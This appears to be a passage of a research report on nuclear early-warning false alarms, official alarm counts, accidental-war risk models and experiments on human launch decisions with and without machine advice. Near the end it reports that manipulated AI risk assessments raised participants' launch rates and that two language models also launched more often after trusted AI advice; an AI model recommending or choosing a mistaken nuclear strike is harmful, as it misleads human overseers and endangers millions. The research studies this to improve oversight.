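It took much longer to end the alarm than to doubt it. *3/6 June False Indications*, a Pentagon talking paper (Budura, 1980), gives the times of the main steps. The klaxon for the bomber crews sounded about two minutes after the first threatening missiles appeared. The Pentagon command center convened a missile display conference after about 14 minutes and a threat assessment conference after about 26, and ended the second after about 32, by which time an ICBM would have landed. The duty officer called the second conference mainly to make sure everybody knew there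 was no threat, but it triggered further precautions. The Pacific commander's airborne command post took off, and Hart and Goldwater place the takeoff after the NORAD commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warning returned. This time officials did not escalate it to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), although some bomber crews started their engines again. Outside engineers later identified the chip as the cause, but Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

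Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. But GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, since starting a bomber's engines is a reaction but is many steps short of an attack. During the June alarms, the military took precautions before it had checked the warning, which is sensible if the precautions are harmless, though they might not look harmless to an enemy.

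### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko satellites reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker south of Moscow that received the satellite data. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* calls this the autumn equinox incident. The usual explanation is that the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields were in line at that time of year, so sunlight glinting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust.

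Petrov told the story many times in later life, and the details varied. He remembered a siren and a large red screen showing the word "launch". The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. He doubted it because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and because the system was new and he didn't trust it. The signal had also passed through the computer's many verification levels faster than he thought possible. Operators on a supporting watch told him they saw no missiles, but under the rules he was supposed to go by the computer.

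After a few minutes, Petrov called his superiors and reported a malfunction. He later put his confidence in that judgment at about fifty-fifty. He felt relief only when the time for the missiles to land had passed and nothing had happened. He also believed that his colleagues, career soldiers without his civilian education, might have passed the alarm on as real.

Podvig and others dispute the common conclusion that Petrov saved the world, arguing that Soviet procedure required more than his report before any launch. Petrov could not fire anything himself. He assessed the satellite data and reported to his commanders, who would also have data from ground radars, and a launch required a decision by the country's leaders. When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations similarly said that no state would decide to use nuclear weapons on data from a single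 system. The mission had an obvious interest in making Soviet command look safe, but it was describing dual phenomenology, the ordinary practice of checking a warning against a second type of sensor.

If they are right, and Petrov had mistakenly reported an attack, the Soviets would have waited perhaps fifteen minutes, until any American missiles were within range of their radars. The radars would then have shown nothing.

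The main reply is that Soviet leaders might not have waited. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and parts of the leadership feared an American surprise attack. Blair thought that leaders told an attack was under way, with only a couple of minutes to respond, would have chosen to retaliate.

Few Soviet records of that night are public, so outsiders cannot settle the question. The evidence supports the view that Petrov correctly rejected an alarm that his computer rated as highly reliable, before he could check it against radar. This counts in favor of human assessment, though it comes from one officer on one night, and he called his decision close to a guess. It is much weaker evidence that another officer would have caused a war, because at least one planned check remained between Petrov's report and a launch.

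### Real rockets, misread

In other false alarms, the sensors detected a real object. On 3 October 1979, an American radar at Mount Hebo picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile from a submarine. Odom got a call at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

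The following March, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training. Early tracking data give only a range of places where a missile might land, which officers call a threat fan. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The satellites and radars had detected the launch correctly, but at first nobody could tell the officers where the missile was going.

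On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. A single missile made some military sense, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could blind its radars before the main attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase he would have used to authorize a launch. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

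Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time, and that remark is much of the evidence that the 1995 alarm was a close call. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have wanted to look in command. Even so, Russian officers took a single rocket seriously, although Petrov had dismissed five missiles twelve years earlier as too few for an attack.

### Where the errors and the corrections came from

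| Alarm | What the machine reported | Source of the error | Source of the correction | How high it rose | Time to correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thule, 1960 | Possible missile attack | Radar echoes from the moon | NORAD and SAC officers; the system had predicted no impact points | NORAD and SAC | Unknown |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | Test scenario in the live system; exact cause unknown | Officers comparing the display with satellite and radar data | Threat assessment conference; fighters and command aircraft took off | Doubts within 1 minute, judged false in 6 to 8 |
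| NORAD, June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Faulty communications chip | Officers comparing displays with each other and with the sensors | Threat assessment conference; bomber crews started engines | Doubts within minutes, closed after about 32 |
| Oko, 1983 | Five American ICBMs | Sunlight on clouds | Petrov's judgement, then the absence of radar detections | Petrov's superiors | A few minutes, by his account |
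| Norway, 1995 | Possible submarine missile | Real research rocket; launch notice not passed on | Further radar tracking | President Yeltsin | Minutes |

People may have contributed to the 1979 error, and they certainly contributed to the 1995 one, when someone failed to pass on a message. Much of the evidence that corrected the errors came from machines, namely satellites and radars that had detected nothing. These cases are therefore not simply examples of people correcting faulty machines.

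Most of the corrections used information that a computer could have had. In 1979 and 1980, a simple program could have compared NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data and flagged the contradiction within seconds. After June 1980, NORAD added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, and installed monitors that sounded an alarm whenever its equipment sent a real attack warning. Thule's engineers similarly built a filter to reject radar echoes from the moon. In 1995, a program with Norway's launch notice could have matched the rocket to the announced site and dates.

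The source of the data mattered more than whether a person or a computer checked them. The 1979 scenario was designed to look like an attack, and it briefly fooled NORAD's crew. Software given only the data on that display would probably have classified it as an attack too. The officers at SAC and the Pentagon did better because they had separate access to the sensor data, which a computer would also have needed.

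This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because engineers wrote the new checks after they knew how the system could fail. Before June 1980, NORAD had not guarded against a line test turning into an attack warning, and GAO attributed the alarm partly to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. The officers hadn't foreseen this fault either, but they could see that no real attack would look like the displays PBS describes, which went from two missiles to zero and then to 200. Their ability to recognize an unfamiliar fault is the best argument for human judgement in these records.

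Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would be harder to automate. A program could easily discount reports of only five missiles, but it would then also discount a small real attack. The rule makes even less sense against a country that has only a few missiles. Deciding when to apply it requires a judgement about who might attack and why, which the sensors cannot provide. Petrov's distrust of a new system would be easier to copy. Designers could make a program assign lower confidence to a warning when the satellite has a short record or is viewing the Earth in unfamiliar light. By Petrov's account, the Soviet computer did not do this.

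### What the cases leave out

These are only the alarms that officials declassified or participants chose to describe. The National Security Archive reported in 2012 that a smaller failure on 28 May 1980 preceded the June failure and had stayed out of the public record for more than thirty years. Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD did not record the false data that its own computers and communications equipment generated before June 1980. Crews may have dismissed many other alarms too quickly for anyone to write them down. The survivorship problem applies here too, because a false alarm that nobody caught might have started a war that left no one to record it.

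The American cases also come from relatively calm periods. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan thinks officers might have launched bombers or done worse if the 1980 alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. The cases also don't show how two warning systems would affect each other. Journalists asked Pentagon officials at the time whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own, which could then alarm the Americans further. One official could only say he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

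None of these alarms involved a real attack, so their most serious gap as evidence is that they show almost nothing about how many attacks people would miss. A machine trained only on them would learn to ignore alarms. Hart and Goldwater saw part of this problem in 1980. They noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after the crews had recognized the data as false, and they asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with a few stray signals, which the events of that night could not show.

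## Official counts, inspections and risk estimates

The famous alarms of 1979 and 1980 were a tiny fraction of the warnings that American crews assessed in those years. Counts of these warnings reached the public for a short time. They are the closest thing to an open record of how the warning chain performed day to day, and researchers later used them to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war.

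### Thousands of conferences, a handful of serious alarms

Hart and Goldwater gave the Senate these counts of the conference calls in which officers assess warnings:

| Level | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
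| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

Crews held a routine conference when a sensor detected something that was neither threatening nor ambiguous, or when someone moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. They held about four of these a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in early 1980. Possible threats came up once or twice a week in 1979 and two or three times a week in early 1980.

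*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives a longer series. From 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 conferences a year on possible threats, and 999 in total. There were two threat assessment conferences, the next level, in each of three years and none in the other four. So about one possible threat in 170 went past the first level, and none is known to have led to a missile attack conference.

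The yearly total depended on how many rockets other countries launched, how sensitive the detectors were, and how readily officers called a conference, so its sixfold range does not show that crews became six times better or worse.

The counts also leave out the false messages from NORAD's own equipment, which nobody recorded before June 1980. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that these might occur two or three times a year.

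Even the most serious alarms are hard to count. Hart and Goldwater listed four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and the first half of 1980, but GAO listed five, adding the second alarm caused by the faulty chip, on 6 June 1980. The White House memo from that day put the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference, which supports the count of four. GAO's report is also inconsistent about which false alarm came from the Mount Hebo radar.

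A bigger discrepancy concerns 1978. On 21 June that year, the Pentagon command center held a seven-minute threat assessment conference, which ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in one of its radar systems. The radar was among the last sensors that would detect an attack, so an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski that this was the third such conference of the year. The series that Barrett and colleagues used has no more than two conferences in any year. If Odom counted correctly, there were at least seven between 1977 and 1983, not six.

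Barrett and colleagues write that NORAD has chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, but they do not give its reasons. Secrecy could have a military purpose, since the rates might help an enemy work out how sensitive the detectors are, but it also spares NORAD embarrassment. The lack of recent figures is not evidence that false alarms have become rarer. A current count of the launches or heat signals that satellites detect each year would only partly fill the gap, because it would show the crews' workload but not how often they mistake something harmless for an attack.

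### What the auditors looked at

GAO reviewed the warning system four times between 1978 and 1981. Most of its criticism concerned how the Air Force had bought and managed NORAD's computers. Eight contractors had worked on a modernization program under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The program began in 1968, and GAO did not expect it to reach its first working stage until November 1981. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also made NORAD use standard military computers that did not meet its needs.

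GAO also considered which false alarms could happen again. It thought better procedures and software could have prevented the two kinds of failure inside NORAD (test data on live screens and the faulty chip). It was less hopeful about preventing false alarms caused by misleading sensor data, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

Four years later, in September 1985, GAO told Congress that the system still used incompatible computers and that the central command center still lacked an uninterruptible power supply, which it would not have until that November. Such faults matter at least as much for missed attacks as for false alarms, since a command center that loses power may be unable to report anything. The audits did not measure how often officers misjudge a warning.

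### What tests of the crews measure

The military regularly tests the people in the chain, but mostly on other skills. Some exercises rehearse missile attack conferences. On 6 October 1977, President Carter and senior officials joined an exercise that simulated a conference about a surprise nuclear strike on the United States. According to the National Security Archive, this was the first such exercise to involve a president, and Carter may have ordered a mock retaliatory launch. The Joint Chiefs designed the exercise to familiarize him with the procedures for using the nuclear war plan.

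*Ivory Item* (Odom, 1977) says that a rehearsal six days earlier reportedly went extremely well except for one major detail. The Pentagon duty officer had not connected the White House switchboard at the start, so when Defense Secretary Brown asked for Brzezinski to join, nobody could add him in time. Such exercises can catch failures like this one, which could keep advisers from helping a president. But the drill practiced responding to an attack, and an exercise in which the attack is always real trains people to act quickly but cannot show whether they would recognize a false alarm.

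Launch crews take written tests, practise in simulators and undergo inspections. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test. At one point the Air Force had taken about 90 launch officers off duty, nearly half of those at the base. Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force secretary, blamed a culture in which officers felt they had to score 100% to be promoted, although 90% was enough to pass.

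The cheating made the written scores nearly useless as evidence of what those officers knew. It also fits Sagan's argument that people in nuclear organizations hide mistakes to protect their careers. It provides little evidence about false alarms, though, because launch crews check orders rather than warnings.

The Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or hold certain posts in their command and control. Commanders and medical staff check for problems such as drug or alcohol misuse, mental illness and untrustworthy behavior, and can remove someone from nuclear duties. The program is meant to prevent sabotage, unauthorized acts and mistakes by people who are unfit for duty, but an officer who is fit for duty can still misread an ambiguous signal.

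| Check | What it mainly measures | Does it measure judgement of ambiguous warnings? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conference exercises | Speed, communications, knowledge of procedures | Only if some of the simulated warnings are false |
| STRATCOM's launch estimates | Whether crews can carry out a valid order in time | No |
| Written tests of launch crews | Knowledge of procedures | No |
| Personnel Reliability Program | Fitness and trustworthiness | No |
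| GAO audits | Equipment and management | No |

Warning crews also follow checklists, and an inspector can easily see whether they have completed every step. Hart and Goldwater thought checklists would be very useful under the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that they could cover every possible situation. They asked whether training gave officers the right balance between following the list and using their own judgement. The SAC duty controller who sent bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980 would have scored full marks on a test of compliance. Afterwards, the Air Force changed his instructions so that, under most conditions, he would first compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

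### Wallace, Crissey and Sennott: will the alarm end in time?

Without a measured error rate, researchers have tried to calculate one using probabilistic risk assessment. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that this method can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened by analyzing the sequences of events that could lead to it. Engineers use it for nuclear power plants and spaceflight, but Hellman warns that it is difficult to apply to nuclear deterrence.

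Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, applied NORAD's false-alarm data to a long crisis between the superpowers, assuming that both sides would launch on warning. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur in about half of such crises.

The basic idea is a race between two clocks. One measures how long the crew needs to recognize that an alarm is false, and the other how long leaders can wait before they must launch or risk losing the ability to respond. Barrett and colleagues adopted this part of the model and gave it a simple form. If crews need y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, leaders have w minutes, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, then

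P(alarm still unresolved at the deadline) = e^(−w/y).

The table applies this formula to the most likely values in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013). Those values come largely from Wallace and colleagues. The calculation uses an average resolution time of 3.5 minutes and the decision times for a crisis, when one kind of sensor would be enough to start the launch decision.

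| Apparent attack | Time to decide | Alarms still unresolved at the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICBMs fired at the United States | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| ICBMs fired at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles fired at the United States | 3.25 minutes | About 40% |
| Submarine missiles fired at Russia | Almost none | Almost 100% |

At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, American crews would hold about twelve conferences on possible threats during a 30-day crisis. The chance that at least one would outlast the deadline would be about 3.5% if all twelve looked like ICBM attacks, and about 99% if they all looked like submarine attacks. The chance depends far more on how much time leaders have than on whether there are ten alarms or fifteen, so Wallace and colleagues recommended dismantling weapons with short flight times. They also recommended better communication between the superpowers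 in a crisis.

Wallace and colleagues' 50% is the chance of a dangerous false alarm during a long crisis, not the yearly chance of a nuclear war. As Barrett and colleagues point out, they did not estimate how often crises occur. An unresolved alarm would put great pressure on a leader to launch, but the leader could still refuse.

The exponential distribution is an assumption too, and Barrett and colleagues say it rests mainly on mathematical reasoning, not data. If alarms last 3.5 minutes on average, it implies that only about one in 9,000 would last 32 minutes or more, as the conferences on 3 June 1980 did. But the command posts had rejected that warning long before the conferences ended, so whether that night fits the model depends on what counts as resolving an alarm. The more relevant measure is probably the time until nobody with influence over a launch still believes the warning, which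 the NORAD counts do not include.

### Barrett, Baum and Hostetler: a yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability that false alarms would cause a war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to a disaster. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of paths that would each be enough to cause the disaster.

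In the model, a false alarm in calm periods leads to war if it reaches a threat assessment conference, officers promote it to a missile attack conference, and the leader decides to launch. In a crisis, an alarm at the lowest level can also lead to war, because it counts as serious if crews cannot resolve it before the deadline. The model also includes nuclear terrorist attacks that look like an attack by the other country, but these contribute little to the result.

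The extra path reflects Blair's account of NORAD's rules. He wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so one mistaken sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. An attack is more likely in a crisis, which justifies some of this, but under these rules dual phenomenology would no longer protect against a false alarm when leaders were most inclined to believe one.

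These are the main inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conferences on possible threats, per country | 43 to 255 a year | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences, per country | 0 or 2 a year | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
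| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that a leader launches after a false alarm reaches them in a calm period | Average of 1 in 3 | One case, Norway 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | Average of 1 in 2 | No cases |

A computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the risk for each draw. The average risk was 2% a year and the median was 0.9%. Ninety percent of the results lay between 0.02% and 7% a year, or one war in 5,000 years to one in 14 years. Barrett and colleagues also ran a version that assumed no leader would launch because of a false alarm in calm times. The average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a range of 0.001% to 5%.

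In the main version, crises account for about half of the average risk, although the inputs imply that the two countries spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis. The other half comes from calm periods and depends heavily on an assumption about leaders.

Yeltsin, in 1995, is the only leader known to have considered launching because of a false alarm, and he did not launch. Barrett and colleagues first treated every probability of launching as equally likely, then updated on that one case, which gave an average of one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so they kept the full range from 0 to 100%, which averages one half. Both averages reflect a lack of evidence rather than any study of how leaders behave. If the true chance were 1 in 100 in both situations, the average risk would fall from 2% a year to about 0.05%.

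The NORAD counts have little effect on the estimate for calm periods, because the model uses a similar rule to estimate how likely officers are to promote an alarm. Suppose there had been two serious alarms a year for 37 years, and officers had promoted none of the 74. The rule would put the chance of promoting the next one at 1 in 76, so officers would be expected to promote 2/76, or 0.026, alarms a year. With only one serious alarm a year, the chance would be 1 in 39, and the expected number would still be about 0.026. Halving the number of false alarms would barely change the result, since officers would also have had half as many chances to show that they could reject them. Multiplying 0.026 by the one-in-three chance of a launch gives about 0.9% a year, close to the share of the average risk that the full model assigns to calm periods. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that, for this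 reason, fewer false alarms do not reduce their estimate in proportion.

Decision time is the other strong influence. If both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that the missiles would take as long to arrive as ICBMs, and each believed the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one country did so, the risk would fall to 0.5%. The formula for unresolved alarms depends only on the ratio of the time needed to resolve an alarm to the time available to decide. Resolving alarms twice as fast would therefore help as much as doubling the decision time, though neither would help if a leader had no time at all.

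Barrett and colleagues checked their 2% estimate against the 37 years since 1975, when they assume the current systems came into use. The absence of an accidental war in that period rules out a yearly risk above about 8%, with 95% confidence. Their estimate is below that limit, but so is almost any estimate that someone might seriously propose. They also note that Hellman had put the yearly risk of a failure of deterrence from all causes at around 1%. His figure is weak support for theirs, because it covers more kinds of war and their model took its probability of a crisis from his work.

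Barrett and colleagues also assume that Russia's warning system performs like the American one and that false-alarm rates from around 1980 still applied in 2013. They think some inputs, including the chances of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism, are probably too high, but that the model may leave out other ways a war could start. They advise readers to rely more on the ranges and overall trends than on specific values. That seems right, because the model can show that short decision times and crises are dangerous, but it cannot show that the existing chain fails 2% of the time or at any other specific rate.

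### What human baseline can be stated

A limited baseline is possible for one task, keeping false alarms from reaching the president. American crews held 999 conferences on possible threats between 1977 and 1983, and no false alarm is known to have led to a missile attack conference. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still have been as high as 0.3% per conference, which at about 143 conferences a year would be one false alarm reaching the president roughly every two years. Barrett and colleagues knew of no American missile attack conference in the 37 years they considered, which lowers the upper bound to about 8% a year, or once every twelve years. For most of that time, however, the absence of known cases depends partly on what the military chose to disclose.

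Both bounds describe officers, procedures and several sensors working together, mostly in peacetime, so they do not give an error rate for an individual officer or for judgement during a crisis. Many of the 999 cases may have been easy, and similar ones may have come up repeatedly. There is no human baseline for missed attacks, because none of the conferences concerned a real attack on North America.

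A better baseline would come from testing crews on a mix of realistic attacks and false alarms without telling them which was which. Testers could then count separately the attacks that crews missed and the false alarms they mistook for attacks, and run software on the same cases. The military may have run such tests in secret. The public counts are no substitute for them, so anyone who claims that a machine is more accurate than the officers on duty has no published human error rate to compare it with.

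## Experiments on people making nuclear decisions, with and without machine advice

Researchers cannot test presidents or warning crews in a real nuclear attack, so they give volunteers hypothetical ones. This lets them change one thing at a time, such as the available options or a machine's advice, which is impossible with historical cases. Most of these experiments study the decision to use nuclear weapons, and few test whether people can tell a real warning from a false one, which is the warning crews' task.

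### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), built the best-known experiment, a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit after the nickname for the president's code card. A volunteer takes the oath as president and then learns that nuclear missiles are heading for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the volunteer has 15 minutes to respond and chooses among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. A volunteer who waits may lose the American ICBMs in their silos.

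Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project.

Press accounts report that 90% of the 79 participants launched. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, gives two-thirds. The two figures might come from different parts of the project, since a seminar abstract from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security mentions one experiment and two controlled observations. But Weiner and Kütt don't seem to have published a paper with a launch rate for each part.

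Weiner and Kütt's data deposit, *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), contains transcripts of what participants did and of interviews with them afterwards, which should settle the matter. They asked the archive to withhold the files until December 2025, and the public description of the deposit gives no results. For now, it is safest to say only that most participants launched.

Both figures are launch rates, not error rates. A launch is an error only if no attack is under way, and it is unclear from the public descriptions of the simulation whether the missiles are real. Every launch was an error if they aren't, and none was if they are, though some may still have been unwise. To measure errors, Weiner and Kütt would have needed both real attacks and false alarms, as would a fair test of warning crews. Launch rates of 95% for real attacks and 10% for false alarms would suggest good judgement, while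 90% for both would mean that players could not tell them apart. Results from a single scenario with no right answer are consistent with either possibility.

The simulation provides some evidence about how people decide under pressure. Riles says participants launched even after hearing that the warning was uncertain or might be a false alarm. Weiner's explanation is that people in a crisis fall back on the language and habits of military institutions and try to protect weapons rather than lives. According to the Princeton abstract, the results cast doubt on whether any US president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike.

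That may well be true, but a high launch rate alone doesn't prove it. Under the threshold formula, launching can be rational for someone who is fairly sure of the attack and thinks waiting would do great harm. The players' reasons would be better evidence. A player who launched to save the missiles in their silos, and forgot that submarines could retaliate later, overestimated the harm of waiting. The interviews might show how many players did this.

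The launch rate is also relevant to one of the weakest inputs in the risk model by Barrett and colleagues, the 50% chance that a leader would launch after a false alarm in a crisis. If that chance were two-thirds, the yearly risk from crises would rise from about 1% to about 1.3%, and if it were 90%, the risk would rise to about 1.8%. Both increases are small compared with the model's overall uncertainty, so the disagreement over the launch rate matters less here than whether volunteers in headsets behave like presidents.

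### How the options change the choice

IFSH describes players in the Nuclear Biscuit as choosing among retaliatory strikes. A player who hears only a list of strikes may not think of refusing them all, so the list may have raised the launch rate.

Weiner tested this idea in a separate survey experiment. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when the list of options included "don't launch" than when it contained only strikes with different death tolls. Some of the people who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner infers that they had wanted to refuse but lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option they hadn't been offered.

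Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente suggest in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that the effect is substantial. They write that most people choose some form of retaliation when the list of options omits "no launch", and many choose "no launch" when it is included. Neither account gives percentages, and their reading list cites the underlying paper, by Weiner, Slovic and three others, only as a manuscript.

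A less alarming explanation for the result is that people who take surveys may assume they have to pick something from the list, whereas a president does not have to. But a president who first hears the options with minutes left might also be reluctant to go beyond them. Weiner wants every briefing to present "do not launch" as prominently as the strikes. This would take almost no effort and would not change the president's power to refuse.

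Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, tested a different change to the list of options on 2,957 American adults. Respondents read a mock news article about a war that began when Iran attacked the United States. The United States would eventually win on the ground, but most versions of the article gave the number of American soldiers expected to die first. Respondents could continue the ground war or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. About half were told the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and the rest were told 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone chose again among the ground war, the bomb that would kill 100,000 and the bomb that would kill 2 million.

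| Choice | People first offered the 100,000-death bomb | People first offered the 2-million-death bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one bomb on offer at first | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| The smaller bomb, once both were on offer | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| The larger bomb, once both were on offer | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Either bomb, once both were on offer | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Among people who had first seen the smaller bomb, adding the larger one barely changed total support for a nuclear strike, and support for the smaller bomb fell slightly. About 12% of the smaller bomb's supporters moved to the larger bomb, and 9% went back to the ground war. These published figures don't show an overall decoy effect, in which a terrible option makes a merely bad one look attractive, although Scientific American described the result that way before the study was published.

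Adding the option of a smaller bomb had a much bigger effect. Support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40%, because about a fifth of those who had rejected the larger bomb accepted the smaller one. One respondent wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain".

Some of this rise is consistent, since someone can accept 100,000 deaths to end a war but not 2 million. The difference between the two groups at the end is harder to defend, because both then had the same three options. Among people who had first considered the smaller bomb, 32% chose a nuclear strike, compared with 40% of those who had first considered the larger one. With more than 1,200 people in each group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the order in which respondents saw the options changed what they chose.

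The number of American soldiers at risk also strongly affected support. Support for the smaller bomb was 13.8% when the article gave no figure for American losses and 50% when it predicted 40,000 deaths. The number of Iranian deaths had less influence. Until expected American losses reached 8,000, about as many people supported killing 2 million civilians as supported killing 100,000.

Willingness to use nuclear weapons varied widely between individuals. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* scored respondents on eight attitudes that it treats as signs of punitiveness, such as support for the death penalty. Those who held at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Republicans supported the strikes more than Democrats did, but most of that gap disappeared among people with similar scores. In the United States one person decides whether to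 launch, so the president's character could matter more than the average response of any sample.

The study is about starting a nuclear war to end a conventional one, so respondents never had to judge whether a warning was real. It is more relevant to the effect of advice. Whoever designs the list of options, or the software that presents it, can influence the decision without giving false information about the attack, so more accurate warning would not remove this influence.

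### A wrong warning from a trusted machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over evidence that contradicts it. An experiment for an undergraduate thesis tested for it by putting 113 people in a position like Petrov's, where a computer warned of an attack that the other evidence didn't support.

Each participant worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 105 seconds for each. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated how likely North Korea was to launch, and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger.

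One group worked without help. The other two also saw risk assessments, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data but which the experimenter had manipulated. In the fifth crisis, the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. One of these two groups had seen reliable assessments in all four earlier crises, while the other had seen one obvious error, in which a low-risk crisis was rated as very dangerous.

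| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI with a clean record | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The numbers of people are inferred from the percentages and the total of 113. Advice from a trusted AI more than tripled the launch rate, but only 11 people in that group launched. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two groups runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points, so an effect probably exists, but its size is very uncertain.

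The AI's advice seems to have influenced people by making them think an attack was more likely. Participants who trusted the AI gave higher estimates of the danger, and participants in general tended to launch once their estimate passed about 61%. Under the threshold formula, launching at 61% would be reasonable only if a mistaken strike were no more than about one and a half times as bad as wrongly holding back. A pre-emptive strike might destroy some missiles before they launched, which would make holding back worse than it is once missiles are in the air. Even so, 61% is a low threshold for starting a nuclear war, and people might demand more certainty if the deaths were real.

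The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much protection a human in the loop provides. Without an AI, about 91% of participants held back in the fifth crisis, so one might expect people to stop about 91% of such errors by a machine. When the AI had a clean record, only 69% held back, so people still blocked most of its errors but let through about three and a half times as many as expected. This is a common-cause failure, because the machine's error also misleads the person who is supposed to catch it.

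The thesis can't show whether people deferred to the AI because it was a machine, since no group received the same advice from a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive. A president already receives advice from the STRATCOM commander, so the practical question is whether mistaken advice would mislead leaders more often if it came from software than from officers. The experiment also used only one test crisis, and 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Two language models that worked through the same crises also launched more often after advice from a reliable AI.

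Seeing the AI fail once brought the launch rate back almost to that of the group without an AI. If this result can be replicated, officers could learn to resist automation bias by watching their software fail in training. But the groups were too small to show that the bias had disappeared, and the experiment did not test the opposite mistake, ignoring a correct warning. Officers who have learned to distrust their software might dismiss a real attack. The training would improve judgement only if it helped them tell good advice from bad, rather than making them trust all advice less.

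A very reliable machine could make this problem worse. In the late 1970s, American crews regularly assessed possible threats, which gave them plenty of practice at doubting warnings. Software that filtered out nearly all of these threats would give crews less practice, so they might trust it most just before its first serious error, unless exercises regularly included simulated errors.

### Larger studies of people working with AI

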